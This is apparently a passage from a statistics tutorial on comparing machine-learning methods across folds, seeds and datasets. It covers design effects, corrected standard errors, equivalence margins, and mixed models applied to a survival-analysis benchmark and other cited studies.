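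Szwed attributed the insignificant ANOVA on datasets to the limited sample size, but 21 datasets were enough for a clear result once the analysis compared classifiers within datasets. The Friedman test makes this comparison by ranking classifiers within each dataset. Its p-value of 2.2 × 10⁻¹¹ for accuracy, like the blocked F, indicates real differences between classifiers. Demšar (2006), in *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets*, recommends the Friedman test for comparing several classifiers over several datasets, followed by tests that find which ones differ.

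For the follow-up, Szwed used the Nemenyi test, which calculates how far apart two classifiers' average ranks must be to count as different. That distance is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of rankings averaged. For 13 classifiers, it is about 4.0 places with one ranking for each of the 21 datasets and 1.8 with one for each of the 105 folds. Szwed ranked by fold, and the test found no significant difference in accuracy between the fuzzy cognitive map and two versions of the support vector machine. Ranking by dataset would probably have left more classifiers statistically indistinguishable from the fuzzy cognitive map.

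### How many observations the folds are worth

Folds from one dataset are neither independent nor exact copies of each other. The intraclass correlation r measures where they lie in between. It is the share of the variance that lies between datasets rather than between the folds of one dataset. If n scores come in groups of m with correlation r, their mean is as precise as a mean of this many independent scores:

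effective sample size = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × r)

The denominator is called the design effect. For 105 folds in groups of five:

| Correlation r | Design effect | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 105 |
| 0.1 | 1.4 | 75 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 35 |
| 0.9 | 4.6 | 23 |
| 1 | 5 | 21 |

The F values in Szwed's paper give a rough estimate of r. If the five folds of each dataset had identical scores, F would rise by a factor of about five when the analysis uses folds instead of datasets as observations. It rose by factors of 4.5 for accuracy and 4.7 for macro F1, which correspond to r of roughly 0.83 and 0.88. The 105 folds therefore carry about as much information as 23 or 24 independent observations, only two or three more than the number of datasets.

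When a language model answers the same question repeatedly, its answers can have a correlation of almost 1. *GYROval* (2026), which measures the cultural values of language models, presented 225 short scenarios to each model 30 times. At a temperature of 0, which removes most of the randomness, the 30 answers to each scenario were nearly identical. Counting all 6,750 answers as independent would have made the standard errors about 5.5 times too small (the square root of 30). The benchmark therefore first converts the 30 answers for each scenario to a proportion.

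The formula needs the correlation of the quantity being tested. Shared difficulty makes scores from one dataset highly correlated, but it cancels in the difference between two classifiers. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026), an experiment with AI models that edit software, therefore calculates r from paired differences. *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (2026), a study of errors in the records that AI agents write for themselves, found with 44 random seeds that average scores had a design effect of 3.75, but paired differences between conditions did not. It would therefore be a mistake to apply the 23 observations from the previous paragraphs to the gap between random forest and the decision tree, because the correlation of the fold differences may be much lower than 0.9.

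Estimates of r also need a sanity check. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026) tests language models on about 5,200 questions about industrial equipment, generated from 118 expert rules. It reports a correlation r of about 0.9 between questions from the same rule and an effective sample size of about 130. For a model with 75% accuracy, an r of 0.9 would mean that accuracy has a standard deviation of about 0.41 across rules, but the average reported standard deviation is 0.22. That corresponds to an r of about 0.2 and an effective sample size of roughly 500.

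A paired t-test comparing the benchmark's two best models, which does not depend on this estimate, gave p = 0.154 with the 5,180 questions as observations and p = 0.507 with the 116 rules. Neither result is significant, but using questions as observations makes the evidence for a difference look stronger than it is.

### Overlapping training sets on a single dataset

An analyst with only one dataset can't average the folds when comparing how well two classifiers learn from that kind of data, but the folds are still dependent because their training sets overlap. In five-fold cross-validation, any two training sets share three quarters of their rows. If those rows happen to favour one classifier, it will probably look better in both folds.

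A common remedy is the correction of Nadeau and Bengio (2003), which enlarges the standard error of the mean difference. With R differences whose standard deviation is s:

- ordinary standard error: s × √(1 ÷ R)
- corrected standard error: s × √(1 ÷ R + test size ÷ training size)

*Model validation in machine learning* works through an example with 50 differences that have a mean of 0.025 and a standard deviation of 0.040. Each split uses 90% of the data for training and 10% for testing. The ordinary paired t-test has a standard error of 0.0057, which gives t = 4.42 and p = 0.000055. The corrected standard error is 0.0145, which gives t = 1.73 and p = 0.091.

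Repeating the cross-validation reduces only the 1 ÷ R term. Even with unlimited repeats, the corrected standard error in the example would be 0.040 × √(1/9) = 0.0133, so t would never exceed 1.88. The ordinary test has no such limit, so reshuffling the same rows enough times would make any difference significant.

*The Variance Brain Foundation Models Forgot* (2026) predicts cognitive test results from brain data, using ten-fold cross-validation repeated 20 times. The corrected standard error was about 4.8 times the ordinary one, so the 200 fold-level differences gave an estimate about as precise as nine independent differences would.

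*Time for a change* (2016), a tutorial on comparing classifiers, expresses the same correction as a correlation between scores, equal to the fraction of the data in the test set. With ten folds this correlation is only 0.1, but even that has a large effect when hundreds of scores share it.

The correction is an approximation. Nadeau and Bengio derived it for random splits, and *Time for a change* notes that researchers have since applied it to cross-validation, where the test sets do not overlap. No exact alternative is available, because Bengio and Grandvalet proved in 2004 that no universal unbiased estimator exists for the variance of a k-fold cross-validation score. A significant corrected result shows only that the classifier is better on data from the same source as that dataset.

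### Ninety pairs from eight cells

Two results can also be dependent because they come from the same training run. A neural network changes during training, and researchers usually keep the version with the best validation score. In *Minimal Superior Penalties*, Ahmadian (2026) studied validation scores that add a penalty for each wrong prediction. Ahmadian compared a published penalty with a smaller one, just large enough to guarantee that every correct prediction scores better than every wrong one.

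The experiment had nine cells, each a combination of a dataset and a training condition. The original eight covered two image datasets, MNIST and CIFAR-10, each with normal training, less data, wrong labels added, and both problems together. Ahmadian later added a ninth cell with a third dataset. Each cell had five training runs with different seeds. For each run, Ahmadian chose which version of the model to keep in two ways, from the whole run and by stopping early, and recorded the macro F1 on the test data for each choice. This gives 90 pairs of scores (9 cells × 5 seeds × 2 ways of choosing), and each pair has one score per penalty.

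The table gives results for the study's two validation scores, the Brier score and the logarithmic score. The p-values come from the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences by absolute size and compares the ranks of the positive and negative differences.

| Unit of analysis | Brier: gain from larger penalty | p | Logarithmic: gain from larger penalty | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 pairs | 0.0031 | 0.017 | 0.0029 | 0.017 |
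| 8 planned cells | 0.0036 | 0.50 | 0.0034 | 0.125 |
| All 9 cells | 0.0031 | 0.625 | 0.0029 | 0.219 |

The gain in macro F1 is about 0.003 in every row. It is significant when tested over the 90 pairs, even after Holm's correction for the two scores (p = 0.034), but not when tested over the cells. Ahmadian chose the analysis by pairs before seeing any results and realised only afterwards that it overstated the number of independent observations. The paper keeps that analysis only to illustrate pseudoreplication and bases its conclusions on the cells. Choosing a test in advance stops a researcher from picking a favourable one later, but it does not make the observations independent.

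The 90 pairs also contain much less information than 90 nonzero differences would. The two penalties often selected the same version of the network, so many differences are exactly zero, and the standard Wilcoxon test ignores those. The reported test statistic and p-value are consistent with only about 15 nonzero differences.

The analysis by cells also could not have produced a p-value below 0.05 for either score. For the Brier score, five of the eight cells are tied, which leaves three nonzero differences. Even if all three favour the same penalty, the lowest p-value the Wilcoxon test can return is 0.25. For the logarithmic score, with five nonzero differences, the lowest is 0.0625. The high p-values are therefore no evidence that the penalties perform equally well.

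The confidence interval is more informative. For the Brier score, the 95% interval for the gain from the larger penalty runs from −0.002 to 0.009. Another way to judge the design is the minimum detectable effect, which *Code-Anchored Review Feedback* defines as the smallest true effect that a study would find significant with 80% probability:

minimum detectable effect = (t₀.₉₇₅ + t₀.₈₀) × standard deviation ÷ √n

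The two t values are quantiles of the t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. With eight cells and a standard deviation of 0.0067, the minimum detectable effect for a t-test is 0.008, more than twice the gain Ahmadian observed. This estimate is optimistic because the eight cells come from only two datasets, and Ahmadian warns that they are not eight independent samples of classification problems in general.

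### What more seeds establish

Independent runs can mislead too, because enough of them make even a tiny effect significant. Suppose two classifiers score 0.850 and 0.851 on the same dataset, averaged over many training runs, and that the standard deviation between seeds is 0.01 for each (invented numbers). With n seeds per classifier, the standard error of the gap is 0.01 × √(2 ÷ n). The gap becomes significant when it reaches 1.96 standard errors, which happens at:

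n = 2 × 1.96² × (0.01 ÷ 0.001)² = 768

With about 770 seeds per classifier, an observed gap of one correct answer per thousand would therefore be significant, and the analysis would be correct. If the true gap is 0.001, the result of a 770-seed experiment would be significant only half of the time, because the observed gap is as likely to fall below 0.001 as above it. An 80% chance of significance requires about 1,570 seeds per classifier.

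| Gap | Seeds per classifier for p = 0.05 at this observed gap | Seeds for an 80% chance of detecting this true gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.010 | 8 | 16 |
| 0.005 | 31 | 63 |
| 0.002 | 192 | 392 |
| 0.001 | 768 | 1,570 |

At the small end, the numbers are slightly too low, because a t-test with few seeds needs a larger t value than 1.96.

Additional seeds average out the randomness of training. After 770 seeds, an analyst knows quite precisely how well each classifier does on average when retrained on the same data and tested on the same items. The analyst also knows how much a single run can differ from that average, which matters to anyone who will train the model only once. However, extra seeds, like extra splits of the same data, add no information about how the classifiers would do on other data.

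The choice of test items alone can produce a gap larger than 0.001. Suppose the test set has 1,000 items, and exactly one of the two classifiers is right on 10% of them. Across fresh test sets of that size, the gap would vary with a standard deviation of about √(0.1 ÷ 1,000) = 0.01, ten times the gap that repeated seeds made significant.

For a claim about new datasets, the limiting number is the number of datasets. In another invented benchmark, the true gap between two classifiers varies from dataset to dataset with a standard deviation of 0.02, and scores on one dataset vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.01. The variance of the average gap is:

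0.02² ÷ datasets + 2 × 0.01² ÷ (datasets × seeds)

| Datasets | Seeds per dataset | Runs per classifier | Standard error of the average gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 50 | 0.0066 |
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 0.0063 |
| 40 | 5 | 200 | 0.0033 |

Using four times as many datasets halves the standard error, whereas using twenty times as many seeds reduces it by 5% and takes five times as many runs. The first term of the formula treats the datasets as a sample from a larger population, as a random effect does in an ANOVA.

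*Memory or a Clock?* (2026) applies this reasoning to networks that learn to act in small simulated worlds. It trained a network with memory and one without on the same 30 seeds, then separated the variance of the scores into parts for the training seed, the map, the combination of the two, and the randomness of each evaluation. Map difficulty cancels when both networks are tested on the same fixed set of maps, but a claim about new maps needs an extra term for the variation between maps, which more seeds cannot reduce.

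The right unit of analysis therefore depends on the claim:

| Claim | Independent observations |
|---|---|
| This trained model beats that one on similar data | Test items, or groups of related items |
| This learning method beats that one on this training and test set | Seeds |
| This learning method beats that one on data from this source | New samples from the source, or resampled splits with a corrected standard error |
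| This learning method beats that one on datasets of this kind | Datasets, with close relatives counted once |

Using too few seeds is also a problem, and many papers report only three. *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* points out that the lowest p-value a two-sided sign test can return is 0.25 with three seeds and 0.016 with seven. In that study, the estimated variation between seeds was almost zero with three seeds but substantial with larger samples. *When +1% Is Not Enough* (2025) recommends training the old and new methods with the same seeds and data splits and analysing the differences. It warns that an improvement of one or two percentage points, measured with three seeds, is usually too weak to count as significant.

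### Reporting the size of a difference

Because a p-value does not measure the size of an effect, Krishnamachari recommends reporting the difference in natural units first, then its confidence interval and the conditions under which it holds, and the test result last.

The interval can also support a claim that two classifiers are practically equal. Before the experiment, the analyst chooses a margin, the largest difference that would not matter in use. If the whole 95% interval lies within the margin on both sides of zero, the data support equivalence. Three comparisons from this section, with an assumed margin of 0.005, come out differently:

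| Comparison | Gap | 95% interval | p | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two classifiers, 770 seeds each (invented) | 0.001 | 0.000 to 0.002 | 0.05 | Practically equal |
| Two penalties, 8 cells (Ahmadian, Brier score) | 0.004 | −0.002 to 0.009 | 0.50 | Undecided |
| Random forest and decision tree, 19 datasets (Szwed) | 0.058 | 0.033 to 0.083 | 0.0001 | Different |

An analyst who looked only at p-values would report a difference in the first row and might report equality in the second. The intervals show that the first two classifiers are interchangeable for most purposes on that dataset, and that the penalty experiment was too small to be conclusive. A stricter margin would change the first conclusion. If a gap of 0.001 meant a thousand fewer errors in a million medical images, it could matter, but the analyst would need evidence that it persists on new images.

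## Datasets as a sample: mixed models in a survival benchmark

To support a claim about new datasets, an analysis has to treat the datasets it used as a sample from a larger population. Mixed models do this by combining fixed effects, which work like the coefficients of an ordinary regression, with random effects, which are level effects treated as draws from a population. In *What Survival Benchmarks Don't Tell You*, Dening, Kavak and colleagues (2026) used mixed models on a benchmark of survival analysis, which predicts the time until an event such as a patient's death or a machine's failure. Many records in such data are censored, meaning the event had not happened when observation ended.

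The benchmark compares ten methods (two linear, three based on trees and five neural networks) on 49 datasets. Dening and colleagues tuned each method's settings on validation data using three different metrics and treated the choice of metric as a factor, which gives 10 × 49 × 3 = 1,470 planned runs. They averaged each score over five folds, so the folds do not count as extra observations. About 150 runs failed, mostly on datasets with many rows or many features.

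They fitted one model to each of four metrics:

- C-index: the share of comparable pairs that a method puts in the right order, with 0.5 for guessing
- integrated Brier score (IBS): the squared gap between predicted survival probabilities and outcomes, averaged over time (lower is better)
- MAE-PO ratio: the average error in the predicted time, divided by the error of a baseline that predicts the same survival curve for everyone
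- X-CAL: a calibration error (lower is better)

The first three also served as the criteria for choosing settings.

### The equation, term by term

ηᵢⱼₖ = β₀ + αᵢ + γⱼ + (αγ)ᵢⱼ + mₖ·δ + mₖ·θᵢ + uₖ

- ηᵢⱼₖ is the prediction for method i, tuned with criterion j, on dataset k. It is the expected score itself for the C-index and IBS, and its logarithm for the other two metrics.
- β₀ is the general level.
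- αᵢ is the effect of the method, γⱼ the effect of the selection criterion, and (αγ)ᵢⱼ their interaction.
- mₖ holds four standardised properties of the dataset: the share of censored records, and the logarithms of the number of rows, the number of features and the time range. δ holds their coefficients.
- θᵢ holds four more coefficients for each method, which describe how differently that method responds to each property.
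- uₖ is the random intercept of dataset k, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance σᵤ².

The random intercept absorbs whatever makes a dataset easy or hard for all methods and is not explained by the four properties. Suppose the fixed effects predict an average C-index of 0.70 for a dataset, but the methods average 0.80 on it (invented numbers). Most of the surplus of 0.10 goes into uₖ:

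uₖ ≈ surplus × σᵤ² ÷ (σᵤ² + residual variance ÷ number of runs on the dataset)

For the C-index, σᵤ² is about seven times the residual variance. With 30 runs on a dataset, uₖ takes up 99.5% of the surplus, and with one run it would take up 88%. This matters because some methods failed on difficult datasets, which would distort a table of simple averages.

### What the coefficients show

For a given method and dataset, changing the selection criterion changes only γⱼ and (αγ)ᵢⱼ, so the other terms cancel in the difference. The table gives the estimated effect of tuning for IBS instead of the C-index, with the probability of direction (explained below) in brackets where it is at least 0.90.

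| Method | Change in C-index | Change in IBS | X-CAL multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | +0.001 | −0.083 (≥ 0.99) | 0.08 (≥ 0.99) |
| SurvTRACE (neural) | +0.002 | −0.068 (≥ 0.99) | 0.14 (≥ 0.99) |
| DeepHit (neural) | −0.001 | −0.032 (≥ 0.99) | 0.47 (≥ 0.99) |
| DeepSurv (neural) | +0.009 (≥ 0.90) | −0.020 (≥ 0.99) | 0.73 (≥ 0.95) |
| CoxNet (linear) | −0.009 (≥ 0.90) | −0.002 | 0.85 |
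| Random survival forest | 0.000 | −0.001 | 0.96 |

The X-CAL coefficients are on a log scale, so XGBoost's −2.521 multiplies X-CAL by e⁻²·⁵²¹ ≈ 0.08, a 92% reduction. Tuning for IBS greatly improved the flexible methods' predicted probabilities but hardly changed how well they rank cases.

Some large log coefficients describe an improvement over very bad results. Tuning DeepSurv for MAE-PO instead of the C-index has a coefficient of −4.474 for the MAE-PO ratio, a 99% reduction in error. But DeepSurv tuned for the C-index beat the simple baseline on only 20% of datasets, and its error was an extreme outlier on 55% of them. When tuned for MAE-PO, it beat the baseline on 55% of datasets.

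The θ coefficients and the property effects show which methods suit which datasets. A one-standard-deviation increase in the log number of features raised IBS, where lower is better, by 0.026 for DeepHit, 0.027 for CoxKAN and 0.020 for SurvTRACE. For the number of rows, Dening and colleagues report IBS improvements of "+0.041 to +0.049" for XGBoost, DeepHit and SurvTRACE. An improvement in IBS should be negative, so either they reversed the sign or the numbers belong to another metric, such as the C-index. The four properties vary only between datasets, so these coefficients are estimated from at most 49 datasets, however many runs the benchmark contains.

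### Probability of direction

Dening and colleagues fitted their models with Bayesian methods, which update a prior distribution for each unknown with the data to give a posterior distribution of plausible values. The probability of direction is the share of the posterior on the more likely side of zero. It ranges from 0.5, when both signs are equally likely, to 1. If 97% of a coefficient's posterior lies below zero, its probability of direction is 0.97.

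Unlike a p-value, which assumes a true effect of zero, the probability of direction starts from the data, the model and the prior, and gives the probability that the effect has a particular sign. The two nevertheless carry nearly the same information. With a weak prior, the conversion is roughly:

two-sided p ≈ 2 × (1 − probability of direction)

*A Probabilistic and Syntactic Account of Variable Clitic Agreement*, a linguistics paper, gives 97.5% as the equivalent of p = 0.05. By that conversion, the survival benchmark's thresholds of 0.90 and 0.95 correspond to p ≈ 0.20 and p ≈ 0.10. A reader who reads one star in the coefficient table as the usual 5% level will overrate the result.

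The published table compares the three criteria for nine methods and four metrics, which makes 108 contrasts. Of these, 46 have a probability of direction of at least 0.90, and 32 reach 0.99. If no contrast had a real effect, about 22 would reach 0.90 and about two would reach 0.99. For the C-index, only five of the 27 contrasts reach 0.90, about as many as chance alone would give, and none reaches 0.95.

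A low probability of direction does not show that an effect is absent. Makowski, Ben-Shachar and colleagues (2019), in *Indices of Effect Existence and Significance in the Bayesian Framework*, fitted regressions to 36,000 simulated datasets. With larger samples, both the p-value and the probability of direction gave stronger evidence of an effect when one existed, but neither changed when there was none. To look for evidence that an effect was absent, they examined how much of the posterior lies within a range of negligible values. A high probability of direction also doesn't show that an effect matters. *Illustrating Bayesian Indices of Effect Existence and Practical Significance in Anesthesiology Trials* found that one can be very sure of the direction of a treatment's effect and still unsure whether its size is relevant.

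### Shares of variance in a mixed model

For the C-index, the random intercepts account for 67.4% of the variance and the fixed effects for 23%, which leaves about 10% as residual. The fixed effects account for 52.6% of the variance in IBS and 70.9% in X-CAL. In MAE-PO, 42.7% of the variance is residual, because a few predictions had very large errors.

Dening and colleagues conclude that ranking ability is largely a property of the data, while calibration is a property of the model. The variance shares support this less well than they seem to, because the fixed effects include dataset properties. X-CAL falls as the share of censored records rises, regardless of method, and that variation counts towards the 70.9% attributed to fixed effects. Separating the contribution of methods and criteria from that of dataset properties would show how much of the fixed share researchers can control. The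 X-CAL and MAE-PO shares are on a log scale, so they are not directly comparable with the other two.

### Fixed or random datasets

An analyst could instead give each dataset its own fixed coefficient. In a complete benchmark, this would give the same estimated gap between two methods, and the same standard error, as a random intercept, because the difficulty shared by both methods cancels either way. But 48 dataset coefficients would account for every difference between datasets and leave nothing to estimate δ from. A random intercept lets the analyst study dataset properties and unexplained difficulty together. It also allows prediction for a dataset outside the benchmark, since σᵤ² describes how far such a dataset is likely to lie from the average.

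Treating datasets as fixed effects limits the conclusions to these 49 datasets, while treating them as random effects can extend the conclusions to similar datasets. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction for the questions in a language-model benchmark. They call performance on the benchmark's own questions benchmark accuracy, and performance on the wider set of similar questions generalized accuracy. NIST's *New Report*, which summarises their work on 22 models, notes that generalized accuracy has wider confidence intervals, and that some pairs of models differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

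### What a random slope adds

A random intercept lets datasets differ in difficulty but assumes that each method's advantage is otherwise the same everywhere. In an invented benchmark, models P and Q have five runs each on six datasets, with a standard deviation of 0.01 between runs. P's average lead on the six datasets is:

0.06, 0.05, 0.02, 0.01, −0.01, −0.01

The mean lead is 0.02. A random slope adds a term for each combination of model and dataset, so the lead can vary between datasets.

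| Model equation | Standard error of the lead | t | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random intercept only | 0.0045 | 4.5 | < 0.001 |
| Random intercept and slope | 0.0121 | 1.65 | 0.16 |

With only an intercept for each dataset, the variation in P's lead goes into the residual, and the standard error is calculated as if the lead varied independently across the 30 runs per model. There are only six leads, one per dataset. With a hundred runs per model on each dataset, the intercept-only standard error would fall to 0.001, while the other would stay at about 0.012.

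The slope's estimated standard deviation is 0.029, so if P's leads over Q follow a normal distribution around 0.02, Q would beat P on about one new dataset in four.

The survival equation has no such slope. Its θ coefficients let a method's advantage vary only with four measured properties of a dataset. In TabReliBench, 62 properties barely predicted which datasets suited which model, so four are unlikely to capture everything. Each method has three runs per dataset, one per criterion. If the criterion has little effect on a method's results, these runs are nearly copies, and the standard error of the gap between two such methods could be too small by a factor of up to √3 (about 1.7).

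A method's unexplained advantage on a dataset affects the comparisons between criteria less, because it cancels when one of the method's scores is subtracted from another. These comparisons can still hide variation between datasets. CoxNet's C-index coefficient for switching to IBS is −0.009, but the median change across datasets is 0.000, so a minority of datasets must account for the average loss.

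Hardy and colleagues include terms of this kind in their model of AI agents on nine benchmarks. Each language model has one effect that persists across benchmarks and another that is specific to each benchmark. Adding tasks to one benchmark cannot reduce the uncertainty from the benchmark-specific effects. They project that spreading the same number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one would raise the reliability of the ranking from 0.44 to 0.75.

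### Why few datasets are a problem

A variance estimate is only as good as the number of levels behind it. If datasets differ normally and the scores have no noise, the 95% interval for the true standard deviation, relative to the estimate, is:

| Datasets | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.52 × estimate | 6.3 × estimate |
| 5 | 0.60 × estimate | 2.9 × estimate |
| 10 | 0.69 × estimate | 1.8 × estimate |
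| 49 | 0.83 × estimate | 1.25 × estimate |

More runs per dataset do not narrow these intervals. Noise between runs adds to the uncertainty, because software has to separate it from the slope variance. If the leads happen to vary less than expected from noise alone, a standard program sets the slope variance to zero, which reduces the model to the intercept-only model although the analyst did not choose it.

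Bayesian priors can keep the estimate away from zero, but with only three or five datasets the result depends heavily on the prior. Hardy and colleagues used such priors because each of their benchmarks covered only two or three scaffolds. Online-Mind2Web had two scaffolds, and the estimated agreement between them on the ranking of models was 0.15, with a 95% interval from 0.004 to 0.58.

### An ANOVA with dataset pairs as subjects

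Repeated-measures ANOVA is an older way to let a model's advantage vary across datasets. Feger, Boland and Dietze (2025), in *Limited Generalizability in Argument Mining*, used it to compare four language models that decide whether a sentence contains an argument. They trained each model on each of 17 datasets and tested it on all 17, giving 289 pairs of training and test data. They repeated everything three times with new samples and new starting weights.

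The ANOVA treats each dataset pair like a subject in a psychology experiment, measured under every condition. The factors are model (four levels) and sampling (three levels), and the response is macro F1. The ANOVA tests the model factor against the interaction between model and pair, so it counts variation in a model's lead between pairs as uncertainty, as a random slope does.

The test assumes sphericity, meaning that the difference between two models has the same variance over the pairs, whichever two models are compared. The Greenhouse-Geisser ε measures how far the data depart from this assumption. With four models, it ranges from 1 (no departure) to 1/3 (the largest possible departure). Feger and colleagues found ε = 0.56 and corrected the p-value, which is equivalent to multiplying both degrees of freedom by ε, from 3 and 864 to about 1.7 and 484.

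The effect of the model was significant (F = 69.47, corrected p < 0.05), while sampling and its interaction with the model had negligible effects. The generalized eta squared for the model was only 0.03, because its total includes the large differences between dataset pairs. Partial eta squared, calculated from F, would be 0.19. In the follow-up tests, only comparisons involving WRAP, a model pretrained for this task, were significant. WRAP averaged 0.61 and the others averaged 0.56 to 0.58, a moderate difference relative to its variation (Cohen's d of 0.39 to 0.49).

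The 289 pairs come from only 17 datasets, though, and each dataset appears in 33 of them. If WRAP suits one test dataset, all 17 pairs that use it for testing share the advantage. A mixed model could account for this with separate random effects, including slopes, for the training and test datasets.

In a second experiment, Feger and colleagues trained models on 16 datasets at a time and reported one score per test dataset, which allows a rough check. Over the 17 datasets, WRAP's average lead over BERT, a standard language model, is 0.025. A paired t-test on the published scores gives t = 2.0 and p ≈ 0.06, compared with t values between 8 and 10 in the follow-up tests over 289 pairs. More than a third of WRAP's total lead in the second experiment comes from TACO, a dataset of tweets. Feger and Dietze created both TACO and WRAP, and designed WRAP for Twitter.

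### From a 2024 proposal to current practice

In *LMEMs for post-hoc analysis of HPO Benchmarking*, Geburek, Mallik and colleagues (2024) proposed mixed models for comparing hyperparameter-tuning algorithms. Their basic model has a fixed effect for the algorithm and a random intercept for the benchmark. To decide whether a term belongs, they fit the model with and without it and compare twice the difference in log-likelihood with a chi-squared distribution. In one synthetic example, adding a seed effect for each algorithm raised the log-likelihood from −708 to −582, and the estimated variances correctly showed the one algorithm that depended on the seed.

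They reanalysed data with 50 seeds per benchmark and found two benchmarks where supposedly bad starting advice for the algorithms was not bad. They also warned that a poorly chosen model can produce false positives, and suggested a simple ANOVA when in doubt. An intercept-only model with 50 seeds per benchmark carries that risk because it has no term for an algorithm's advantage on a particular benchmark.

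Other researchers have since adapted the approach. *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* (2025) tests how the format of answer options affects accuracy on questions about images, with a random effect for each combination of model and dataset. *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* (2026), a study of search systems, uses random effects for datasets and for the queries within them, because the datasets have unequal numbers of queries. *AI Cartography* (2026) treats every factor in a set of leaderboard scores as random, including the model's architecture, the benchmark and the contributor, and reports each factor's share of the variance.

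### Benchmark datasets are not a random sample

Dening and colleagues chose the 49 survival datasets to cover a wide range, from 26 to 100,000 rows and from 3 to 15,500 features, rather than drawing them at random. Forty-three come from one repository, and 41 of the 49 hold clinical or molecular data. A critic can reasonably ask which population σᵤ² describes, and Dening and colleagues advise readers to treat overall rankings as a description of the benchmark's datasets.

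The usual reply is that datasets can be treated as random effects without having been drawn at random, as long as the analyst has no reason, after accounting for the fixed effects, to expect one dataset to score above another. The analyst also has to name the population. Hardy and colleagues describe theirs as contemporary agent evaluations, and say that these choices "delimit the inference". Someone who refuses to treat the datasets as a sample must also refuse to generalise from them, but readers of benchmarks generalise all the time. A random slope at least includes the variation between the observed datasets in the interval.

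Part of the assumption can be tested. Hardy and colleagues compared their estimates of model ability with results on four held-out benchmarks. The average rank correlation was 0.79, compared with 0.46 for simple average scores. Each comparison covered only 6 to 20 models, so the advantage is uncertain.

The reply does not correct for a lopsided collection, because it widens the interval without moving its centre. Only two of the 49 survival datasets come from engineering. If neural networks did unusually well on machine failures, the benchmark average would barely reflect it, and two datasets are too few to estimate how much engineering data differ from the rest.
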